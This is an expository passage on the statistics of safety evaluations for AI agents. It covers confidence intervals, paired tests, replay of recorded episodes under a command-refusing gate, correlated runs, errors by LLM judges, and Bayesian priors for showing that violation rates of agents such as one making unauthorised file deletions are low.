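### Overlapping intervals and leaderboards

Readers who see only an error bar for each agent tend to check whether the bars overlap. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, explains that if two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, but that intervals can also overlap when the difference is significant. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists as a common error the belief that overlap rules out a significant difference.

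Suppose agent A has 20 violations in 4,000 episodes and agent B has 40. Their exact 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.31% to 0.77% for A and from 0.71% to 1.36% for B, yet the conditional test gives a two-sided p-value of 1.3%. The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two margins of error in full, which assumes that both estimates are off by their whole margin in opposite directions. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so for two equally precise estimates the combined margin is 1.41 times one margin, not 2 times. In simulations, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking 84% intervals for overlap came closest to reproducing a 5% test. The conditional test is easy enough to run that such substitutes are unnecessary.

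Leaderboards add the problem of multiple comparisons. If ten agents all have a violation rate of 1% and each is tested on 300 episodes, the agent with the fewest violations will have less than one on average, and the one with the most will have about six. Someone who applies the ordinary test to just these two may well find a significant difference, even though their true rates are equal.

The simplest remedy is again to divide the 5%, this time among all the comparisons (the Bonferroni correction). Ten agents form 45 pairs, so each pair gets 0.11%. If one agent in a pair has no violations, the other then needs 11 instead of six for a two-sided test to show a difference. Distinguishing a violation rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes about 10,000 episodes per agent instead of 4,670. An evaluator who decides in advance to compare a new agent only with its predecessor needs no correction, because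 that is a single comparison.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the same check to accuracy leaderboards. Of 40 pairwise comparisons among five open models, 11 had gaps too small to detect with 80% power at the benchmark's size. Correcting for the 40 comparisons raised this to 14. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small even without a correction. Safety benchmarks have far fewer episodes, so the ranking of agents with low violation rates will often be mostly due to chance.

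### Testing both agents on the same scenarios

When both agents run the same scenarios, a scenario provides no information about which agent is safer if both violate the rule or neither does. McNemar's test, published in 1947, therefore uses only the discordant scenarios, those in which exactly one agent commits a violation. If the agents' violation rates are equal, each agent is equally likely to be the one that commits the violation in a discordant scenario, so the coin argument applies again, with K now the number of discordant scenarios.

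The number of discordant questions, those that one method gets right and the other gets wrong, can be far smaller than the number of questions in the benchmark. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two methods on 200 questions, of which 35 were discordant. With 80% power, the comparison could detect only gaps of at least 8.3 percentage points.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact version of the test is too cautious. In their calculations for up to 100 pairs, its false positive rate stayed below 4% when 5% was allowed. They prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 cases they calculated. In a study of 21 children before and after a transplant, one child had overreactive airways only before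 and seven only after, which gives an exact p-value of 7.0% and a mid-p value of 3.9%. If one agent never violates, the two-sided mid-p test needs five discordant scenarios instead of six. But when there are exactly five, two identical agents will produce a result in which the same agent commits all five violations 6.25% of the time. An evaluator who promises a 5% limit on false positives whatever the number of discordant scenarios should use the exact test.

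Pairing helps when both agents tend to commit violations in the same scenarios. Suppose 1% of scenarios contain a trap that makes B commit a violation every time and A half the time. Their rates are 1% and 0.5%, as before, but A never commits a violation where B doesn't. Five scenarios where only B commits a violation are then enough for a significant result in a one-sided test, and about 1,340 scenarios give an 80% chance of finding at least five. With two separate samples, an exact test would need about 4,100 episodes per agent.

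Pairing helps less when violations are spread across more scenarios. If 2% of scenarios contain traps, and B violates in half of these and A in a quarter, independently, the approximate formula gives about 2,500 scenarios, compared with 3,700 without pairing. If violations can occur in a fifth of all scenarios, with probabilities of 5% for B and 2.5% for A, the two agents almost never violate in the same scenario, and the number is about 3,600, or 3% fewer than without pairing.

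Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15, close to the theoretical 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. Models tend to get the same questions right, so ρ is high. Evaluators of rare violations shouldn't count on a similar reduction unless they know that the agents tend to violate constraints in the same scenarios. Still, using the same scenarios for both agents seldom has a drawback, so it makes sense as the default.

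### Reusing recorded episodes

Pairing can go further when the second agent is a modified version of the first. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded episodes of the current agent and works out which ones the change would have affected. Its main example is an agent that runs commands on a computer while a second model scores each command for risk. The proposed change is a gate that refuses high-scoring commands and lets the agent try again.

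The evaluator replays each recorded episode up to the first step at which the gate would have acted. If the gate would never have acted, the recorded outcome still holds. If the gate ends the episode, the evaluator counts any violation before the stop and declares in advance how to score the rest. If the gate allows another attempt, the recording doesn't show what the agent would have done next, so the evaluator restores the computer to its saved state just before the refusal and runs the episode from there.

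Zhao and colleagues applied this to 7,200 recorded episodes and two such gates. The first would have acted in 14% of the episodes and the second in 41%. They had decided to approve a gate only if they had 95% confidence that the violation rate was at most 25% and that the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. They also ran both gates live for comparison.

| | First gate | Second gate |
|---|---|---|
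| Violation rate, from the recordings alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Violation rate, with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Violation rate, live | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision with reruns | Reject | Approve |
| Decision from the live test | Reject | Approve |

The recordings alone weren't enough to decide either case. Treating every refusal as the end of the episode is an unreliable shortcut. It puts the first gate's rate at 24.5%, and anyone who relied on that figure would have approved the gate.

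Reruns save work because only the affected episodes are uncertain. For the second gate, recordings settled the outcome of 61% of episodes, and 5.7% of all episodes were settled as violations. The overall rate could reach 25% only if 49% of the unsettled episodes contained violations, but in the reruns about 26% did. This difference is easier to detect than the one between overall rates of 16% and 25%. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average number of runs that any valid test needs. With 5% false acceptance and 80% power, the bound for the second gate is about 17 reruns, compared with 77 complete live episodes, assuming the recordings' contribution is known exactly.

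In the experiment, rerunning every affected episode took 31,706 calls to the agent, 15% of the calls in the full live test of both gates. The researchers afterwards calculated the smallest live test that would have reached both decisions at least 90% of the time, and the reruns took half as many calls as that test. Neither comparison counts the calls needed to make the recordings. If the evaluator has to make them specially, the smaller live test takes about half as many calls as the recordings and reruns together. The method therefore saves calls for developers who already have detailed logs or who want to test many changes against the same logs.

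In an earlier experiment with 1,200 tasks, reruns predicted violations in 35 tasks, and the live gate produced violations in the same 35 and one more. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Two separate samples with the same counts would have given a wider interval, with a margin of about 1.1 points either way.

The savings depend on strong assumptions. Everything except the change itself, including the model, the tools and the users, must stay as it was when the recordings were made. Restored episodes must also behave like live ones. If 41% of episodes are affected and restoration shifts their violation rate by five percentage points, the overall estimate shifts by about two points. In all four comparisons with live runs, the live violation rate was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than predicted, which suggests that the predictions slightly underestimate violations.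 The bounds on sampling error also require independent episodes.

The agent also must not react to the change before it takes effect. When the researchers told an agent about a gate that ends episodes, the gate stopped 181 of 400 episodes instead of 153, and the old recordings no longer predicted the agent's behaviour. When they replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of 99 recorded episodes, even with the same inputs and random seeds, so an evaluator comparing two models has to run both from the start.

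## Correlated episodes and misjudged violations

An evaluator who runs 100 scenarios ten times each gets 1,000 episodes, but these usually carry less information than single runs of 1,000 different scenarios. If an agent deletes a file without permission in one run of a scenario, it is more likely than usual to do so in the next run, because the situation is the same. Scenarios written from one template also tend to produce similar results, and all episodes of one agent reflect the same training run. Scoring errors can also distort the measured violation rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, a scorer that wrongly flags 1% of clean episodes will produce about ten false violations for every real one.

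### How much a repeated run is worth

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. It is 0 if one run's result doesn't help to predict another's, and 1 if all runs of a scenario always end the same way. With m runs of each scenario, the variance of the observed violation rate is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent episodes. Statisticians call this factor the design effect, and dividing the number of episodes by it gives the effective sample size. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 episodes are worth about 526 independent ones.

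Each additional run of the same scenario adds less information about the agent's general violation rate. By the variance formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), n observations from a single group are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between observations in the group. This number never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, an evaluator would learn no more about the general rate from a million runs of one scenario than from one run each of ten different scenarios.

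Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times on each question of two benchmarks and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. At 0.5, ten runs of a scenario give about as much information as 1.8 independent episodes. These correlations are for correct answers, though, and the lowest came from a model that was right only 6.6% of the time, so the correlation for rare violations may be lower.

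With a fixed number of runs, adding scenarios is better than adding repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 questions with four runs each can give a standard error 68% smaller than ten questions with 40 runs each. Yet their formula for confidence intervals treats all runs as independent, a mistake that Miller (2024) warns against in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller recommends averaging the runs of each question and computing the standard error from those averages.

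Questions that share material cause the same problem. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, a design effect of about 9.3. For mathematics questions translated into several languages, the ratio was 1.88. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found almost no such effect in Chatbot Arena, where people compare models using their own prompts and rarely repeat one.

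### Clean records and the beta-binomial model

The design effect describes the variance of an observed rate, but a clean record calls for the probability of seeing no violations at all. The beta-binomial model provides it. Each scenario has its own violation probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and runs of the same scenario are independent given that probability. The overall violation rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). The probability that all m runs of a scenario are clean is

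b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

A violation rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1 give a = 0.09 and b = 8.91. The probability that ten runs of a scenario are all clean is then 0.932, and the probability that this happens in all 43 of 43 scenarios is 0.932^43, or just under 5%. The evaluator therefore needs 43 scenarios, or 430 clean runs, to show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the episodes were independent, 299 clean runs would be enough. Multiplying 299 by the design effect of 1.9 gives 568.

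The model requires more than 299 runs because correlation concentrates the violations in fewer scenarios. If runs were independent, 9.6% of scenarios would have at least one violation in ten runs, but here only 6.8% do. The model requires fewer than the 568 runs implied by the design effect because the chance of a clean record depends only on whether each scenario produces any violations. The design effect is based on the variance, which also depends on how many violations each scenario produces. One scenario with five violations adds far more to the variance than five scenarios with one each. The design effect therefore gives extra weight to large clusters of violations, which make little difference to the chance of a clean record. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model for this purpose and treats the effective sample size as a rough guide.

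| Runs per scenario | Scenarios needed | Total runs needed | Total runs by the design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 43 | 430 | 568 |
| 100 | 14 | 1,400 | 3,259 |

The last row depends heavily on the beta distribution. Suppose instead that 9.2% of scenarios have a 10.9% chance of a violation on each run and the rest have none. The overall violation rate is still 1% and the correlation is still 0.1, but the evaluator needs 47 scenarios with ten runs each, or 32 scenarios with 100 runs each.

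An evaluator can't use a clean record to choose between these models or estimate the correlation, because all its results are the same. The evaluator can instead use an estimate from a similar agent that commits more violations, or avoid needing one by testing 299 different scenarios drawn at random. The probability that all of a scenario's runs are clean is no higher than the probability that a single run is clean, so 299 scenarios are enough at any correlation.

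### Which unit to resample

If the record contains violations, an evaluator can use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups of related results instead of single results. How the results should be grouped depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make.

| Claim | What to resample |
|---|---|
| This agent's average rate on these particular scenarios | Runs within each scenario |
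| This agent's rate on new scenarios of the same kind | Whole scenarios, with all their runs |
| This agent's rate on scenarios from new templates | Whole templates, with all their scenarios |
| One agent's rate is lower than another's on new scenarios | Whole scenarios, keeping both agents' results together |
| One training method gives lower rates than another | Whole training runs, and also scenarios if the claim covers new ones |

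Resampling needs a reasonable number of groups. In simulations of small benchmarks with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals with the right coverage.

Training runs are often the scarcest unit. If one training run in five produces an agent that breaks its constraints in 5% of episodes, and the rest produce agents that never do, the training method's average violation rate is 1%. Five training runs would then have a 33% chance of producing no agent that breaks its constraints. It would take 14 runs to have at least a 95% chance of producing one.

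Comparing two methods also takes several training runs of each. If the methods are equally good and each has two runs, the first method's agents will have the two lowest violation rates one time in six. With three runs each, they will have the three lowest rates one time in 20. A one-sided test at the 5% level that uses only the ranking therefore needs at least three runs per method, and a two-sided test needs four.

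### Repeated sampling of the same prompts

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) proposes APST, which runs the same prompts many times to find intermittent failures. The tests used 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. With three responses per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B had a safety score of 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B had 0.989. With 100 responses per prompt, 19.5% of Gemma's responses and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's failed.

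Broadwater concludes that the short test hid a large difference. Repetition makes a prompt that fails occasionally more likely to fail at least once, but it doesn't raise the average failure rate, so it can't explain such a large change. The published labels for the longer test convert to scores of 0.876 and 0.924 on the short test's scale. A score based on three responses per prompt would rarely differ from these by more than about 0.03, so something else, perhaps the scoring, must also have differed between the tests.

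Each model produced 9,000 responses in the longer test. If responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, these would provide only as much information about new prompts as about 180 independent responses. Broadwater acknowledges that treating responses as independent may understate the uncertainty. Gemma fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS if incoherent text counts as a failure, and 11.4 times as often if it doesn't.

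### Doubting that tests are independent

Consecutive tests can also be correlated, for instance when a failure corrupts a program's memory and makes another failure more likely. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model with two unknowns: the overall failure rate and the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If the two are equal, the tests are independent.

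An assessor states a few beliefs in advance, such as 75% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 and a small probability that the tests are positively correlated. Many detailed sets of assumptions fit these beliefs, and Salako and Zhao use the one that gives the least confidence in the software. If the assessor assumes the tests are independent, every clean test raises confidence that the failure rate is below, say, one in 10,000, but if the assessor allows for positive correlation, that confidence first rises and then falls as clean tests accumulate.

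The fall occurs because a long enough clean record favours the pessimistic explanation that the tests are perfectly correlated and the failure rate is just above the limit. In that case all tests share a single result, so a clean record has a probability of 99.99% whatever its length. If the tests are instead independent and the failure rate is one in 100,000, a clean record has a probability of 37% after 100,000 tests and 0.005% after a million.

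After 100,000 clean tests, Salako and Zhao put the 99% bound on the failure rate at 0.0047% if the tests are independent, but at 10% given a 0.35% belief that they are positively correlated. A few failures followed by many more clean tests can even help in the long run, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. If the software might be free of faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. With a 70% prior belief that it is fault-free and a 5% belief in positive correlation, confidence can't rise above about 93%.

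These results mean that more clean runs can't replace checks on the test itself. They come from a deliberately extreme assumption, and they aren't a reason to stop testing early. Evaluators can make perfect correlation much less plausible by resetting the environment between episodes and drawing new tasks at random. Salako and Zhao also mention that a faulty scorer could produce a long clean record, which evaluators can check for by planting known violations.

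### When the scorer makes mistakes

A scorer's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags an episode with a violation, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it flags a clean one. If the true violation rate is r, the share of episodes it flags is

r × s + (1 − r) × f.

Suppose the true violation rate is 0.1%, and the scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of 100,000 episodes, 100 contain violations, and the scorer flags 90 of them along with 999 clean episodes. About 92% of the flags are false, and the flagged rate is nearly 11 times the true rate. This scorer also makes the 299-episode test for a 1% target almost useless, because an agent that never violates its constraints has only a 5% chance of finishing without a flag.

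Few evaluators check enough scores to rule out such a false-alarm rate. Broadwater used a single language model as the judge and reviewed 100 of its 72,620 scores by hand. Even if all 100 were right, the judge's overall error rate could be as high as 3%.

Solving the formula for r gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

r = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. People label a sample of episodes that the judge has also scored, and the evaluator uses this sample to estimate s and f. The confidence interval then allows for sampling error in both the test and the labelled sample. The labelled sample may contain a larger share of violations than the test, provided the judge has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate in both. This is useful when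 violations are rare, because a random sample would contain hardly any.

The correction is still imprecise when violations are rare. With 1,000 labelled clean episodes, the estimate of a 1% false-alarm rate has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. That error alone gives the corrected violation rate a standard error of 0.35 points, 3.5 times the example's true rate. Lee and colleagues compare using human labels this way with having people score test episodes directly, and find that the judge helps most when the true rate is near 50%. By their formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity would help at a violation rate of 0.1% only if its false-alarm rate were below about 0.07%.

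A pass-or-fail test has the same weakness. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the target violation rate into a limit on the share of episodes the judge flags, then lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With the judge above, a 1% target becomes a limit of 1.89%. If the judge scores 10,000 episodes and people have labelled 1,000 clean episodes and 20 violations, the limit drops to about 1.3%. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.1% would then pass about 80% of the time. If people instead scored 1,020 of the agent's episodes directly and allowed four violations, it would pass more than 99% of the time. The judge saves labour only if the evaluator can reuse the labelled sample for other agents.

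### Reviewing flags and finding missed violations

When violations are rare, having people review every flagged episode is usually better. In the example, 10,000 episodes produce about 109 flags, of which about nine are real. If the reviewers are accurate, they remove all the false alarms, and the only remaining errors are violations that the judge missed.

Missed violations increase the number of episodes needed, because the test bounds only the rate of detected violations, which is the true rate r multiplied by the judge's sensitivity s. Showing that r is below 1% takes 299 episodes without a confirmed violation if the judge catches every violation, 332 if it catches 90%, and 598 if it catches 50%. The evaluator also has to estimate the sensitivity. If the judge catches 18 of 20 known violations, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 68%. Using that lower figure, with the 5%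 error allowance split equally between the sensitivity and the violation rate, raises the requirement to 539 episodes. This assumes that the known violations are as hard to spot as the agent's own, which may not be true if the evaluator planted them.

### Judges that treat two agents differently

Scoring errors can also reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose agent A's violation rate is 1% and agent B's is 0.5%, and the judge catches 90% of both agents' violations. If the judge also falsely flags 1% of A's clean episodes and 2% of B's, it flags about 1.9% of A's episodes and 2.4% of B's overall. B then looks worse even though it violates its constraints less often, and running more episodes only increases confidence in the wrong ranking.

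Human review of flags prevents this reversal but doesn't correct for differences in the share of each agent's violations that the judge catches. If agents A and B both violate their constraints in 1% of episodes, and the judge catches 90% of A's violations but 45% of B's, the confirmed rates are 0.9% and 0.45%. With about 4,100 episodes per agent, a one-sided test has an 80% chance of wrongly indicating that B violates less often.

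*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge's scores reversed the ranking of two models, though on accuracy rather than violations. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates on both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better on Qwen's.

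Estimating the judge's errors separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method that relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor correctly found Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates for each model before comparing them, and making weaker claims if those rates differ.

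Measuring a judge's sensitivity to each agent's rare violations requires people to look for missed violations in that agent's unflagged episodes. If they check 1,000 unflagged episodes per agent and find none, missed violations could still make up 0.3% of each agent's unflagged episodes. A comparison between agents with violation rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would therefore still depend on the assumption that the judge is equally sensitive to both agents' violations.

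## What earlier evidence about the agent can add

An assessor often knows something about an agent before testing it. An earlier version may have a long record, or engineers may have placed a simple filter between the agent and the files it could delete. The tests described so far don't take such knowledge into account. Showing a violation rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence takes 2,995 episodes without a violation, whether the agent is a minor revision of a trusted one or completely new.

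Bayesian inference lets the assessor use earlier evidence about the agent through a prior, which gives the probability of each possible violation rate before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test record to produce a posterior, which gives the updated probabilities. From the posterior, the assessor can calculate the probability that the agent's rate is below the target, which a confidence bound doesn't provide.

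### Updating a prior

To update a prior, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each violation rate by the probability of the test record at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the rate is either 1% or 0.1%, with equal prior probability. A record of 299 episodes without a violation has a probability of 5% at the higher rate and 74% at the lower one, so the lower rate has a posterior probability of 94%.

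A prior over all rates from 0 to 1 usually takes the form of a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After k violations in n episodes, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k, so a and b act like counts of earlier violations and earlier clean episodes. Setting both to 1 gives the uniform prior, in which every rate is equally plausible. After n clean episodes, the probability that the rate is at most t is then

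1 − (1 − t)^(n + 1).

For a target of 0.1%, this reaches 95% confidence after 2,994 clean episodes, one fewer than the ordinary test needs. An assessor who sets b to 1,000 starts out 63% confident that the agent meets the target and needs 1,995 clean episodes to reach 95%.

The Jeffreys prior sets both parameters to 1/2. Like the uniform prior, it is a standard choice for people who don't want to assume much, but it requires only about 1,920 clean episodes. Choosing it over the uniform prior therefore cuts the requirement by a third, even though the assessor has no evidence for that choice. Zhao, Robu and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that a complete prior often contains assumptions that nobody has justified. These do little harm when there are plenty of data but can dominate the result when there are few failures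 or none.

### What a clean record predicts

People who deploy an agent may care less about its violation rate than about whether it will violate at all over some period. To find the probability that the next m episodes are all clean, the assessor averages (1 − r)^m over the posterior. With the uniform prior and n clean episodes so far, the average is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this is just over one half. Littlewood describes the same result in hours, based on an argument he published with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993: a system that has run for some time without failure has only a 50:50 chance of running that long again without one. An agent that has completed 299 clean episodes has about an even chance of a violation in the next 299. It would need a record of 29,600 clean episodes for a 99% chance that the next 299 will all be clean. After 10,000 clean episodes, the chance of a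 further million without a violation is about 1%.

The 50:50 figure depends on the uniform prior, and the Jeffreys prior gives 71%. Much stronger predictions require some belief that the agent never violates its constraints. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for an assessor who assigns some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero and assumes the worst about everything else. If that probability is 50%, the chance that a clean record will continue for as long again is at least 82%, however long the record is. The chance of a million more clean episodes after 10,000 is about 52% at worst. A single violation rules out a zero rate, and if the assessor has stated no other belief, the guaranteed minimum drops to zero.

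### The worst prior that fits a limited belief

In conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind Salako and Zhao's results on correlated tests, the assessor states only a confidence c that the violation rate is at most some small rate e, instead of a complete prior. For instance, the assessor might be 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.001%. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the lowest posterior probability that the agent's rate is at or below the target t, which is higher than e.

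For a clean record, finding the worst prior takes two steps.

- The probability c has to lie on rates between 0 and e, all of which meet the target. A clean record is least likely at the highest of these rates, so placing all of c at exactly e gives the agent the least credit.
- The remaining probability, 1 − c, can lie anywhere above e. It counts against the agent only if it lies above t, and a clean record reduces it least if it lies just above t.

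The worst prior therefore has only two points, e and t. The odds that the agent meets the target, after n clean episodes, are at least

c/(1 − c) × [(1 − e)/(1 − t)]^n.

A posterior confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − c)/c) / ln((1 − e)/(1 − t)).

If the target is 0.1% and e is 0.001%, the denominator is 0.00099. If c is 50%, the numerator is ln 19, or about 2.94, and the agent needs 2,973 clean episodes. If c is 90%, the numerator is ln(19/9), or about 0.75, and the agent needs 755.

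| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.001% | Clean episodes for 95% confidence that it is at most 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 80% | 1,574 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 95% | 0 |

This agrees with a theorem by Zhao, Robu and colleagues, which also covers records with failures. In their example for self-driving cars, the ratio of t to e is also 100, and the formula reproduces their requirements of 69 million miles without a fatality when c = 90% and 476 million when c = 10%. So a sceptical assessor needs more evidence than the ordinary test requires, and a confident one needs less.

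A clean record can't support a target below e, however long it is, because the worst prior puts no probability below e. Targets just above e take many episodes to support. With c at 90%, a target of 0.0011% takes about 747,000 clean episodes, compared with 272,000 for the ordinary test.

The advantage of a strong prior disappears after one violation. The worst prior now places the probability c at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, instead of at e, because a violation is least likely at that rate. If that rate is zero, no number of further clean episodes will restore confidence. If it is one in ten million, the assessor with c = 90% needs 9,955 episodes in total, while the ordinary test with one violation needs about 4,740.

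Salako and Muhammad show how much evidence a smooth prior can add without the assessor noticing. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean runs are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will be clean. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below one in a million and below one in 10,000, and assume the worst case for the rest of it. The requirement rises to 46,861 clean runs, so the shape of the uniform prior had in effect supplied about nine-tenths of the evidence.

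*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that a prior that is conservative for one claim can be optimistic for another. For the assessor with c = 90%, the two-point prior above gives an expected violation rate of 0.0011% after 5,000 clean episodes. A different prior that fits the same belief gives 0.0018%, so an assessor who wants a cautious estimate of the expected rate has to find the worst-case prior for that rate separately.

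### What could justify the prior

All of this depends on having a reason for c, and good development practice is a weak one. Littlewood notes that there is little data on how reliable the software from any given process is, and that even good data would describe the average product, while individual products vary.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and counting how many later proved as safe as hoped. For trained agents, this would take a lot of data. Under the uniform prior, eight successes in eight cases give a 90% chance that the ninth will also succeed. To justify c = 90% this way, a developer would need at least eight comparable agents, all with violation rates known to be below 0.001%. Testing for this takes about 300,000 clean episodes per agent, or 2.4 million in all, and saves about 2,200 episodes on the ninth. The method is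 therefore worthwhile only if the records already exist and the new agent is truly comparable to the earlier ones.

A simple safety mechanism outside the trained model is a better source. Littlewood considers a nuclear reactor with a complex software system backed by a much simpler one, which engineers might be able to prove correct. Suppose a flawed backup would fail exactly when the main system does. The probability that both fail is then the main system's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the backup is flawed. If those probabilities are one in 10,000 and one in 100, the result is one in a million, which nobody could have shown by testing the whole system.

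The same reasoning applies to an agent that tries to delete files without permission in 1% of episodes, behind a filter that engineers are 99% sure has no holes. The probability of a forbidden deletion in the next episode is at most 0.01%, which averages over a 99% chance that the rate is zero and a 1% chance that it is as high as 1%. Conservative Bayesian inference requires this kind of belief about the rate.

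The multiplication assumes that the agent's attempts are no more frequent when the filter is flawed. Training could break this assumption, because an agent that trained behind a leaky filter may have learned to try deletions that sometimes succeeded. Testing the agent and the filter separately can't replace the proof. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying agents, notes that a system which fails only when all its components fail gains nothing from component tests if the components' failures may depend on each other in any way. An agent behind a filter is such a system, though the paper makes the point about systems in general.

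Developers can therefore defend a high c for constraints that a small program can enforce, such as limits on file access or spending. No comparable mechanism exists for constraints that require judgement, such as not misleading a customer, so a high c would be based mostly on trust in the training.

### How much evidence a clean record carries

Kaur separates the evidence in a test from the assessor's prior by using the likelihood ratio. The calculation compares an unacceptable violation rate with an acceptable one, half as high in most of Kaur's examples. After n clean episodes, the odds that the agent has the unacceptable rate change by a factor of

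[(1 − unacceptable rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n.

Kaur reports such factors in bits, where each bit halves or doubles the odds. The table shows the results for 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench.

| Rates compared | Clean record | Exactly one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 1.88 bits for the lower rate | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
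| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

How many bits are enough depends on the prior odds that the agent has the unacceptable rate and on how bad each kind of error is. If deploying an unacceptable agent is L times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, deployment makes sense once those odds are at most 1/L. The test therefore has to reduce the odds by a factor of L times their starting value. With L at 100 and even prior odds, that factor is 100, or 6.6 bits. Reaching it takes 915 clean prompts when the unacceptable rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. If earlier evidence had already brought the odds down to 1 to 9, the 0.1% case would take about 4,810.

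An assessor who can afford at most N prompts can turn this around and find the lowest unacceptable rate for which a clean record would be enough. It is approximately

ln(required factor) / (N × (1 − acceptable rate/unacceptable rate)).

With 100,000 prompts and rates that differ by a factor of two, this boundary is 0.0014% if the evidence has to halve the odds and 0.0092% if it has to reduce them a hundredfold. Kaur argues that below the boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

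Conservative Bayesian inference leads to the same comparison, with t and e as the two rates. In the example with c = 90%, the odds that the agent misses the target start at 1 to 9 and have to reach 1 to 19. The 755 clean episodes change the odds by only this factor of 2.1, which is about 1.1 bits of evidence. Each clean episode also provides almost twice as much evidence, because the two rates differ by a factor of 100 instead of a factor of two.

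The table also shows when one violation is stronger evidence than a clean record. For 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at an unacceptable rate of about 0.13%, and the violation is stronger below that rate. This crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts. Kaur summarises the first row by saying that a clean record carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single harm, which is easy to misread because both results favour the safer hypothesis. At a rate of 1%, the assessor would expect about five violations, so seeing only one suggests that the agent is safer than that. A single violation counts against the agent only when the unacceptable rate is below about 0.27%.

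When violation rates are very low, an agent with twice the rate is about twice as likely to produce a violation, so seeing one gives almost exactly one bit of evidence for the higher rate. If the rates were 100 times apart, one violation could raise the odds of the higher rate by up to a factor of 100. A reproducible violation also settles whether the agent can break the rule, which no clean record can do.

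### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Developers often update agents, and the old version's test record may not apply to the new one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues treat the two versions' failure rates as separate unknowns. As before, the assessor states a confidence c that the old version's rate is at most e, but now also states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse. The researchers again find the worst prior that fits both statements.

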